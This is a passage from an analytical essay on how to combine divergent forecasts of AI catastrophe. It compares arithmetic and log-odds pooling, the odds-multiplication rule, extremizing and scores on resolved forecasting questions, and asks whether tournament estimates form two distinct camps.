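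For AI risk, people also disagree about the starting point, which affects which estimates look like the result of a lot of evidence. 0.12% does if you think a sensible person who hasn't studied the subject should say something like 50%, while 20% does if you think predictions of human extinction should start near zero. The commenter didn't claim that the simulation settles such questions, and conceded that toy examples can make any pooling method look good.

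### Do the pooled numbers add up?

The log-odds pool also has trouble when a question has more than two answers. Mennen's post gives an example with three experts and three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds for A are therefore 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is 0.48, which is a probability of 32.5%. The pools for B and C are the same, so the three add up to about 97% instead of 100%. If the experts are asked about "A or B" as a single event, the pool is 67.5%, but adding the separate pools for A and B gives 65%.

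Rescaling the three numbers to total 100% gives each event the correct probability, one third. But someone who asks only about A gets 32.5%, and also asking about B and C raises that to 33.3%. Mennen argued that adding the other questions can only raise the estimate for A, whatever the experts say about them. This is a problem because if you know in advance that asking more questions will raise your estimate, you should raise it before asking them.

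Pettigrew and Weisberg make the dependence explicit by defining the geometric pool only over a chosen list of exclusive outcomes. The choice of list makes only a small difference for A, B and C, but it can make a large one for doom. Take the earlier split of the two camps' estimates into AI seizing power (19% and 0.01%) and people misusing it (1% and 0.11%). With two outcomes on the list, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the pooled risk is 1.7%. With three, it works like this:

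- The geometric means are 0.44% for AI seizing power, 0.33% for misuse and 89.4% for no catastrophe.
- They add up to 90.2%, so we divide each one by that.
- The two kinds of catastrophe together then have a probability of 0.85%.

So the estimated risk halves because the survey asked about causes. A defender of the log-odds pool could say that we should use whichever list people had in mind when they formed their estimates, since that is when the errors arose. I think that's the best available answer, but it requires finding out how each forecaster arrived at their number, and they may not all have done it the same way. Also, the additive-error model can't generally hold for both lists at once. If independent random factors multiply the odds of each cause, the error in the sum of those odds follows a different pattern.

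*Log odds are better than probabilities* is mostly about how convenient log odds are for updating on evidence, but even it treats probabilities as the right units for combining events.

### One forecaster who says zero

As in Bates's survey, a single answer of 0% can veto all the others. Suppose nine people say 20%, and look at what happens as the tenth person becomes more confident that there is no risk:

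| Tenth person's estimate | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.01% | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| 1 in a million | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| 1 in a billion | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 18.0% | 0% |

If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the log-odds pool doesn't exist at all.

The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number, as Bates did with 1%, but the table shows how much the average then depends on the number chosen. Baron and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities and then adjusting the result. When they reason about log odds, they assume that nobody really forecasts 0 or 1.

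There are cases where a veto is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who each see one of two coin tosses. The first person sees heads on the first toss and rules out every sequence that starts with tails. The second sees tails on the second toss and rules out every sequence that ends with heads. Geometric pooling over the four sequences leaves only heads-then-tails, which is the truth. Arithmetic pooling gives that sequence one third and leaves the other two thirds on sequences that one of the two people has seen to be false. (Other methods, such as a version of the harmonic mean, also get this right, so it isn't a special merit of the log-odds pool.)

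Nobody has evidence that rules out an AI catastrophe the way seeing a coin land heads rules out tails. Under the additive-error model, a report of exactly 0% would need an infinite error unless the ideal probability were also zero. A zero in a survey is much more likely to mean that the respondent rounded down or thought the risk was too small to bother with. It would be better to ask the respondent whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a billion, since the answer changes the log-odds pool.

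## What if each estimate rests on separate evidence?

Two doctors separately work out the same drug dose for a patient. Allowing for their own possible mistakes, one is 97% sure of it and the other is 96% sure. When they compare notes, both should become surer, but averaging the two figures would make the first doctor less sure. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take this case from the philosopher David Christensen and argue that the doctors should multiply their odds. Odds of 97 to 3 and 96 to 4 multiply to 776 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

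Under the noisy-signal reading, forecasters make independent errors, and averaging helps cancel them. The doctors have independent evidence, which together supports a more extreme estimate than their average.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose two forecasters start from the same prior, the probability they would give before seeing any of their evidence. Each then sees different evidence, and the evidence is independent given the outcome: once you know whether the catastrophe happens, hearing what one of them saw tells you nothing about what the other saw. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies the prior odds $o_0$ by the likelihood ratio of their own evidence, so they report

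$$o_1 = o_0 \times LR_1, \qquad o_2 = o_0 \times LR_2$$

Someone who had seen everything would multiply the prior odds by both ratios:

$$o_{\text{pooled}} = o_0 \times LR_1 \times LR_2 = \frac{o_1 \times o_2}{o_0}$$

Both reports already contain the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by it once corrects this.

If the prior is 50% and both forecasters say 25%, the pooled odds are 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. Each forecaster found evidence that moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 against, and combining the two justifies 9 to 1 against. But if the prior was already 25%, neither forecaster found evidence that shifts the odds, and the answer stays at 25%. Easwaran and colleagues call a report that should not change your estimate the "break-even" point. For example, if you expect sun on Saturday in Southern California with 80% probability because it is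 sunny there 80% of the time, a friend's estimate of 80% gives you no reason to change yours.

For the estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the unstated prior decides the answer:

| Shared prior | Evidence behind the 20% | Evidence behind the 0.12% | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 1 against catastrophe | 832 to 1 against | 0.03% |
| 5% | 4.8 to 1 for | 44 to 1 against | 0.6% |
| 1% | 25 to 1 for | 8 to 1 against | 2.9% |
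| 0.1% | 250 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 for | 23% |

In the last row, both forecasters, including the skeptic, have found at least slight evidence for catastrophe, so the pooled estimate is higher than either of theirs. In the first row, both have found evidence against it, so the pooled estimate is lower than either. The rule gives the log-odds pool's 1.7% only if the prior was also 1.7%, and the arithmetic pool's 10.1% only if the prior was about 0.27%. Few people who publish a doom estimate say what probability they would have given before looking into AI.

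### When the starting points differ

The two camps may never have had a common prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show that you can still extract someone's evidence if you know their prior. You divide their current odds by their prior odds and multiply your own odds by the result.

A concerned forecaster might start at 10% and move to 20%, while a skeptic starts at 0.1% and moves to 0.12%. Their evidence favors catastrophe by factors of 2.25 and 1.2, respectively. If they share all of it, the concerned forecaster rises to 23% and the skeptic to 0.27%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about 85, even though they now have the same evidence. A third person who started at 1% would end up at 2.7% with that evidence. In this example, the original estimates of 20% and 0.12% mostly reflect where the two people started, and no way of combining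 their evidence will remove that part of the disagreement.

If you don't know the other person's prior, multiplying your odds by theirs combines their prior with yours. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be a sensible compromise when the other person's prior reflects some insight that you lack. For the doom estimates, multiplying the odds for 20% and 0.12% without dividing by anything gives the 0.03% in the first row of the table. That is a quarter of the skeptic's figure, so accepting it would require great respect for both camps' priors.

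The rule can also give the wrong answer when evidence bears on the chance of an event without settling whether it happens. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that multiplying works for hypotheses about a coin's bias but not for the next toss. For the two people who each watched 100 tosses and estimated 20.6% and 1.0%, the right answer was 10.4%, but the multiplication rule gives 0.3%. The two sets of tosses aren't independent given the result of the next toss, because both depend on the bias.

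Much of the evidence about AI risk is probably like this. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if advanced AI is hard to control and 1% if it is easy, and both are equally likely at first, so the prior is 10.5%. Two forecasters each find separate evidence that favors "hard" by 9 to 1, and each reports 18.1%. Their combined evidence justifies 19.8%. The multiplication rule gives 29%, although no amount of evidence about difficulty could justify more than 20%.

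### The jack, the queen and the king

In the 2021 exchange, Ord gave an example in which both averages fail badly. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins, and you want to know the chance that C wins. A looks at their own card and privately tells you 50%, so A doesn't have the king. B also says 50%, so B doesn't have it either. C must have the king, so the right answer is 100%.

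The multiplication rule fails here too. The prior is one third, or odds of 0.5, and both reports give odds of 1, so the rule produces pooled odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. The rule works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, and here they aren't. If C doesn't have the king, then either A or B does, so they can't both report 50%.

Two people would also both say 50% about a fair coin toss whose result nobody had seen, and in that case 50% is right. So, as with the lottery and the virus, no rule that uses only the numbers can be right every time.

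The cards are an unusual case, because each report is much more informative alongside the other than alone, but something similar could happen with AI. Suppose catastrophe occurs if and only if an AI system has dangerous goals and its safeguards fail, and that these are independent with a 10% chance each, so the prior is 1%. One forecaster learns only that the goals are dangerous, another learns only that the safeguards will fail, and each estimates 10%. Both averages give 10% and the multiplication rule gives 55%, but someone who knew both facts would say 100%.

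### Forecasters who share some of their evidence

Most forecasters share some of their evidence but not all of it. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the two extremes, complete overlap and none, with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters each say 2/3, the pooled answer is 2/3 if they watched the same flip of the coin and 4/5 if they watched different flips of it.

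Their model for the cases in between treats information as a large pool of tiny pieces, some counting for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and works out the probability from that, and any two forecasters may have some pieces in common. Suppose each of two forecasters sees 30% of the pool and both say 25%. Their formula then gives:

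| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also has | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 16.6% |
| 0% | 3.7% |

(The last figure is below the multiplication rule's 10% because the pieces jointly decide the outcome, so the forecasters' separate pieces aren't independent once you know it.)

The less evidence the forecasters share, the further the pooled estimate should be from 50%. Forecasting researchers correct for this by "extremizing", which means pushing the average toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to grow with the number and diversity of forecasters, and to shrink when forecasters collaborate or use the same sources. They use this to explain why teams of "superforecasters", people picked for their record in a forecasting tournament, need little or no extremizing. The members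 are well informed and work together, so each forecast already reflects most of what the group knows.

Pushing away from 50% makes sense in their model because a forecaster with no information says 50%. They chose that starting point because it seemed the least informative, and for human extinction it's a strange choice. The multiplication rule shows what to do with a different one. Writing $L_0$ for the log odds of the prior and $\bar{L}$ for the average log odds of the forecasts, it becomes

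$$L_{\text{pooled}} = L_0 + k\,(\bar{L} - L_0)$$

where $k$ is the number of forecasters. This is extremizing away from the prior. If the forecasters share some of their evidence, $k$ should be smaller, and at $k = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary log-odds pool. Take $k = 1.5$ for the two camps. Pushing their log-odds pool of 1.7% away from 50% lowers it to 0.2%, but pushing it away from 0.1% raises it to 6.7%. So someone who extremizes doom estimates in the usual way, because it improves forecasts about elections and wars, is quietly assuming that an uninformed person should give even odds on catastrophe.

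### How much separate evidence do AI forecasters have?

Employees of AI companies have private evidence, because they see unreleased systems and internal test results. But most of the arguments and data about AI risk are public, and people who estimate that risk professionally have usually read the same things.

Forecasters can see the same evidence without using the same evidence. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, a forecaster's information includes only what goes into the forecast, so two people can read the same articles about an election and still have different information. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can say clearly when two people share their evidence. In their example, two people who sort chicks by sex look at the same chick, and one says it is 70% likely to be male while the other says 90%. Neither can explain what they are responding to, and they may be responding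 to different features. Researchers with long experience of training AI systems may also have hunches they can't explain.

Still, the camps would need a lot of unshared evidence to explain the gap between them. The odds for 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of 208. In the basket example, each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads, so one camp would need to have seen the equivalent of nearly eight more heads than the other. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement. Evidence that strong should have moved the other side unless it was very hard to put into words. Most of the gap therefore seems more likely to come from different priors or different interpretations of the same arguments.

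Satopää and colleagues can estimate the overlap from the forecasts alone, since people with mostly the same information tend to give similar numbers. Under their method, a gap this wide would imply that the camps share little information, and the method would extremize accordingly. But it assumes that everyone is calibrated and starts from the same prior, and two camps with identical evidence and different priors would produce the same gap.

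Treating every forecaster within a camp as a separate source leads to absurd results. If eleven people estimate 20% and eleven estimate 0.12%, applying the multiplication rule to all 22 gives a pooled estimate of 99.9% with a prior of 1%, but roughly one in a trillion with a prior of 5%. The result swings this much because the rule compounds all 22 departures from the prior.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest reducing the weights when people's opinions partly depend on one another. If five forecasters provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, you raise each one's odds to the power 3/5 before multiplying. They also warn about multiplying odds when forecasters have already adjusted to each other. Suppose you are 80% sure of something, and two other people who started from even odds are each 60% sure, based on separate evidence. Multiplying the odds takes you to 90%. If the two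 talk first, each moves to 69%, and multiplying their new odds takes you to 95%, because you have counted both people's evidence twice. Many forecasters know one another's doom estimates before giving their own.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the choice between geometric pooling and multiplication depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. The evidence on AI is mostly public, which favors geometric pooling (averaging log-odds) over multiplication. Dietrich and List also argue that averaging probabilities has a "procedural" justification but not an "epistemic" one. Yet with rival models, the average follows from the law of total probability. These claims are hard to reconcile unless choosing between models is a different problem from pooling people's opinions.

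A survey could ask forecasters what estimate they would have given before they studied AI, and which evidence moved them most. The first answer would provide the missing prior, and the second would show how often forecasters are counting the same evidence. Neither answer would be very reliable, since someone who has thought about AI for ten years may not remember their earlier estimate, or may never have had one.

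## Does the record of resolved forecasts favour one average?

On questions that have resolved, the log-odds pool has usually done slightly better than the arithmetic pool. But most of its lead seems to come from its forecasts being more extreme, and the two pools rarely differ much on the kinds of questions researchers have tested.

The comparisons use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. The scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.9998), but their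 log losses are 4.6 and 9.2.

### Two sets of resolved questions

Sevilla's recommendation of the log-odds pool relied mainly on the 2014 study by Satopää, Baron and colleagues that introduced the logit model. The study compared pooling rules on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 questions about world politics. By Brier score, the log-odds pool beat the arithmetic pool and the median. An extremized log-odds pool, which multiplies the average log odds by a factor above 1, did best. In *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla puts the best factor between 1.161 and 3.921 and notes that the researchers fitted it to the same data. The method also scored best even though the forecasts didn't have the statistical distribution it assumes.

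*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why the arithmetic pool did worse. It used four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, averaging the probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by canceling noise, but worsened it by about 0.02, partly by pulling forecasts toward 50%. Averaging probits, a rescaling of probability that closely resembles log odds, removed almost all of that pull. Its advantage was smaller when the forecasters had worked in teams and shared what they knew.

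The other main test came from a reader in the 2021 exchange, who scored the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half the questions had 78 or more forecasters. The reader tried equal weights and also weights that favored recent forecasts:

| Rule | Weights | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | Favor recent forecasts | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | Favor recent forecasts | 0.121 | 0.380 |
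| Arithmetic pool | Favor recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Log-odds pool | Equal | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | Equal | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic pool | Equal | 0.138 | 0.438 |

With the recency weights, the log-odds pool leads by about 5% on either score. A 0.022 difference in log loss means the log-odds pool typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 2% higher, for example 71.6% instead of 70%. The weights mattered more than the choice of pool, since the arithmetic pool with recency weights beat the log-odds pool without them.

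The geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling did slightly better than any of these, with 0.114 and 0.368. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen, and this rule happened to push their forecasts down. When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" on every question, the rule did significantly worse. So a rule can win a comparison like this because it corrects a bias particular to the people in the data.

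### Better forecasts or just bolder ones?

Mennen, who had argued for the arithmetic pool in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, thought the log-odds pool's lead had a similar explanation. Averaging log odds generally gives a result further from 50% than averaging probabilities. If the forecasters were underconfident, any rule that made their combined forecast more extreme would have scored better. Mennen therefore expected the lead to disappear once each pool was extremized by its own best amount.

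Sevilla tried this on the Metaculus data, with factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05. The best versions of the two pools tied on the Brier score, and the log-odds pool kept a lead on log loss. Sevilla later published figures for 899 questions, again with recency weights:

| Rule | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
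| Arithmetic pool, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |

The gap in log loss shrinks from 0.022 to 0.005, so Mennen's explanation accounts for roughly three quarters of it. The table has no margins of error, which makes it hard to tell whether the remaining gap would recur on new questions.

Sevilla chose both factors after seeing how the questions had resolved, which makes both rules look better than they should. A fairer test is to pick the factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions and apply it to the next ones. The reader who had run the original comparison did this, and over about 200 questions the extremized log-odds pool performed practically the same as the ordinary one. A badly chosen factor can also worsen a pool's score. Extremizing the log-odds pool by 2.5 worsened its log loss from 0.370 to 0.386, although it improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115.

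By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters' underconfidence also fell, from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterward. Yet on the most recent 330 questions in one test, the log-odds pool still had the lower log loss, 0.290 against 0.310, and the gap was almost as large as before. This need not count against Mennen, because Ranjan and Gneiting proved that the arithmetic pool can be too moderate even when the individual forecasters are well calibrated. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022) report in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* that this result extends to every average that stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. That includes the log-odds pool, so on questions like these both pools are probably too moderate, and the arithmetic pool more so.

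Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, got a much larger improvement by correcting each person's forecasts for miscalibration before averaging the log odds. This method beat simple averaging by 26.7% on the Brier score and did better on 86% of the problems. But the 26.7% figure combines the effects of the correction and the average, and the correction has to be fitted to forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

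The best result on the Metaculus data came from extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes". This gave a Brier score of 0.106 and a log loss of 0.340, compared with 0.111 and 0.351 when extremizing away from 50%. The improvement supports the earlier argument for pushing forecasts away from the prior. However, Sevilla knew the 36% only because the questions had resolved, and AI catastrophe has no comparable figure.

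### Each score has a matching pool

The choice of score might also seem to favor one pool. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) showed that every proper scoring rule has a matching pool. The Brier score matches the arithmetic pool, and log loss matches the log-odds pool.

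Neyman illustrated this in the 2021 exchange with two experts, one who says 10% and one who says 50%. If you know nothing about pooling, you could pick one of them at random and copy their forecast. The matching pool is the forecast that guarantees the biggest improvement over this, whatever happens. The arithmetic pool here is 30% and the log-odds pool is 25%:

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it doesn't |
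|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, on average | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

On the Brier score, a forecast of 30% beats a randomly chosen expert by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, while 25% does worse than a randomly chosen expert if it happens. On log loss, 25% beats a randomly chosen expert by 0.111 in both cases, while 30% does so by more than that if the event happens but by only 0.042 if it doesn't.

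The reason is easiest to see from how much worse a forecast of $p$ scores if the event doesn't happen than if it does:

$$\text{Brier: } p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{log loss: } -\ln(1-p) + \ln p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a pooled forecast to improve on a random expert by the same amount whether or not the event happens, the difference between its scores in the two cases must equal the experts' average difference. This means averaging the probabilities for the Brier score and the log odds for log loss.

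Neyman advised that your reasons for preferring one score should also affect which pool you prefer. Caring about the difference between 1% and 0.01% favours log loss and the log-odds pool, while treating both as close enough to zero for your purposes favours the Brier score and the arithmetic pool. Neyman didn't conclude that people should pick whichever pool matches their score, since the log-odds pool had done better on Metaculus under both scores. Ord's objection about decisions that depend on the stakes applies to both scores.

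The guarantee also weights both outcomes equally, however unlikely one of them is. For the two camps' estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the log-odds pool of 1.7% improves on a randomly chosen camp's log loss by 0.095 whether or not a catastrophe happens. The arithmetic pool of 10.1% improves on it by 0.006 if there is no catastrophe and by 1.87 if there is one. The arithmetic pool therefore has the better expected log loss if the chance of catastrophe is above 4.8%, and the log-odds pool if it is below. Using the theorem to choose between them would require already having an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is what the camps disagree about.

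### Does the record carry over to AI catastrophe?

The tournament questions were very different from questions about AI catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, and most concerned events less than a year away. When Sevilla simulated groups of ten forecasters, the two pools typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points in the 10% to 90% range, but by up to 18 points when the forecasts ran from 0.7% to 99.2%. David Seaver's 1978 experiment with 100 trivia questions, where individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, found little difference between the pools' scores.

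The Metaculus comparison used forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so a skeptic's 0.12% would have to be entered as 1%. Pooling the log odds of 20% and 1% gives 4.8%, while pooling those of 20% and 0.12% gives 1.7%. The difference between 1% and 0.12% therefore makes the log-odds pool for AI catastrophe much lower, but the Metaculus data can't show whether to trust that difference. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues similarly changed every forecast of exactly 0% to 1%.

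Another reader of the 2021 comparison suggested repeating it for the questions on which forecasters disagreed most, and expected the log-odds pool to do even better there. That test would be much more relevant to AI, but all the scores above combine questions with wide and narrow disagreement.

One hundred unrelated questions would be enough for a good test if, on each, half the forecasters said about 20% and the other half about 0.12%. About ten of the events should happen if the arithmetic pool is right for such questions, and about two if the log-odds pool is right. The arithmetic pool would score better on both measures if six or more events happened, and the log-odds pool would if four or fewer did. Finding questions where the split came from rival world models would be the hard part, because a large gap can also come from typing errors or from one group having seen the news first.

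Satopää and colleagues warn against carrying a pooling rule from one setting to another. They say that every kind of average treats disagreement as noise, and that averaging can lose a lot of accuracy when people disagree because they know different things. They don't consider camps with rival world models, but the same worry applies. If the skeptics and the concerned camp disagree about how the world works, an average's success at canceling random errors in election forecasts is little evidence about how to combine their estimates.

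The log-odds pool also depends more on extreme forecasts being trustworthy. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden give an example where one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, so the log-odds pool is about 3% and the arithmetic pool is 25%. They consider the lower figure sensible if the first expert is calibrated. Without that assumption, a single expert who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens can cause the log-odds pool a loss so large that no later choice of weights makes up for it. Their main result still holds if experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none of them understates a probability by more than a fixed factor.

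Regular feedback helps tournament forecasters avoid such mistakes, but nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction, and the record on shorter-term AI questions is only indirect evidence. If the skeptics' world model is wrong, their 0.12% estimate could be a hundred times too low.

Later work relies on the same evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden cite the 2014 study and Sevilla's 2021 work to show that the log-odds pool performs very well on real data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites the 2014 study for the claim that the log-odds pool often beats the arithmetic pool. These citations support using the log-odds pool for ordinary questions about the next few months, but they add no test on events that some forecasters consider almost impossible.

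## Do AI risk estimates fall into two camps?

The camps at 20% and 0.12% come from a study that recruited people because they disagreed, so it can't show whether forecasters in general divide that way. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a wider group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament answers look more like one very wide spread than two camps.

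### Who took part and what they said

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialized in AI. They answered 59 questions, mostly about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, first alone and then in teams. They also wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so on questions about the years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

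"Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. The blog post *the extinction tournament* (2023) points out that this is a demanding standard, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters.

Participants also received background material, which for AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys. Four of them gave 5%, and the others gave 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. None gave a figure close to 50% or one in a million.

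The median estimates of extinction caused by AI were:

| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 2.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.9 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion over four months did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

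It's tempting to treat these two groups as the two camps, but they are professional categories, and people in the same category disagreed with one another too. Peter McCluskey, whose account *the extinction tournament* quotes at length, took part as a superforecaster and was one of the participants more concerned about AI. (Forecasting skill doesn't separate the worried from the unworried either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.)

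### How wide is the spread?

The institute published the raw answers, and in 2026 a blogger plotted them on a log scale. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates was about 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of exactly 0%. Half of the superforecasters gave estimates between 0% and 0.38%. Even these estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, though they look close together on an ordinary percentage scale.

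Of the 29 AI experts who answered, two gave far lower numbers than the rest. The other 27 were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to near certainty. An exactly even spread on a log scale from 0.1% to 100% would have a median of 3.2%, close to the reported 3%. The blogger described wide spreads and outliers in both groups, but did not describe two peaks in either.

Combining the two groups probably wouldn't produce two peaks either. Two bell curves of equal size and width add up to a curve with two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. The medians for 2100 are 0.9 orders of magnitude apart in odds, so two peaks would require each group's standard deviation to be below 0.45 orders, or a factor of about 2.8. An even spread from 0.1% to 100% has a standard deviation of about 1.0 orders, and the superforecasters' much longer range suggests that theirs is even larger.

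### The number of peaks depends on the scale

Suppose a group's log odds form a single bell curve with its center at 50% and a variance of $\sigma^2$. There are no camps in this group. The density of its members at each *probability* is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2\right)$$

The middle factor appears because the probability scale compresses differences near 0% and 100%. A step of one percentage point near 1% covers about 25 times as much log odds as the same step near 50%, so estimates near 1% sit closer together on the probability scale.

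To find the peaks, take the logarithm of $f$ and see how it changes with the log odds $x$. Its slope is

$$\tanh\frac{x}{2} - \frac{x}{\sigma^2}$$

Near 50%, where $x$ is close to zero, this is roughly $x\,(1/2 - 1/\sigma^2)$. If the variance is below 2, the density falls on both sides of 50%, so 50% is the only peak. If the variance is above 2, the density rises on both sides, so 50% is a trough between two peaks.

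A variance of 2 in the log-odds is a standard deviation of 1.41, or a factor of about 4 in the odds, which is small compared with the disagreement about AI. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten in the odds, the peaks are near 0.5% and 99.5%. A reader could mistake that histogram for a field split between optimists and doomers, although all the estimates came from one bell curve.

Most groups' doom estimates center far below 50%, which makes a false second peak less likely. If the center is 3%, the distribution has a single peak near zero unless one standard deviation multiplies the odds by more than about 14. Beyond that, a second peak appears above 90%.

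The probability scale can also hide camps. Suppose half of a group estimates the risk at about one in a million and the other half at about one in a thousand. A histogram with bars five percentage points wide would put everyone in the first bar, while a log-odds scale would show two groups whose odds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

Log odds are the better scale for testing whether there are two groups, because the noisy-signal reading assumes that errors are symmetric on that scale. If everyone were estimating one quantity with such errors, the log odds should form a single hump, so two clear humps would be evidence against this simple version of the reading.

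### How to test for two groups

One method is the dip test. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data, measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves, and checks whether a sample of the same size from a flat distribution would often show a gap as large. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the peaks, but it does assume that answers vary continuously. People who estimate small probabilities often write 1%, 5% or 10%, and these clusters of identical answers can look like extra peaks.

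The other method is to fit one bell curve to the log odds, then a mixture of two, and compare the fits. The mixture always fits at least as well because it has five adjustable numbers (two centers, two widths and a weight) while the single curve has two, so the comparison has to penalize the extra three. Under a common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, the mixture is preferred only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac{3}{2}\ln n$, which is 5.1 for 29 people and 6.7 for 88.

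Even if a mixture of two bell curves fits the estimates better than a single bell curve, that wouldn't establish two camps. The mixture also fits better when the data have one peak and a long tail, because the second curve can cover the tail. The superforecasters' answers probably have such a tail at the low end, so the mixture should also have to fit better than a single lopsided curve.

Failing the test wouldn't rule out two camps. If there were two equal camps centered on 20% and 0.12%, and members of each typically differed from their camp's center by a factor of ten in the odds, the combined curve would have two peaks, but the trough between them would be only 6% lower than the peaks. A sample of 29 or 88 people is too small to show that dip reliably. The 2026 reanalysis reported interquartile ranges and standard deviations but did not report either test, and with groups this small the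 tests might not have settled much.

Zeros make everything harder. Some superforecasters answered exactly 0%, and anyone running a test on log odds has to do something about those answers first:

- Dropping them removes the most skeptical people and makes a low camp harder to find.
- Replacing them all with one tiny number creates a stack of identical answers. In the mixture fit, the second curve can shrink onto that stack, and its likelihood then grows without limit, so the software "finds" a second group made up entirely of replaced zeros.
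- Treating each zero as "somewhere below the smallest number this person would bother to write" avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

The value substituted for each zero also matters. The reanalysis used one in a quadrillion so that the zeros would show up on the plot. Suppose 80 people give estimates centered around 0.38%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and eight more answer zero. Placing the eight at one in a quadrillion raises the standard deviation to 3.9 orders of magnitude and leaves a wide gap on the plot. Placing them at one in a million raises it only to 1.8.

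Some of the extreme answers may be mistakes. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone estimating that fewer than 100 humans will live in the future.

### Do beliefs about AI form clusters?

Camps might show up more clearly in people's reasons than in their numbers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Field looked at which ratings went together.

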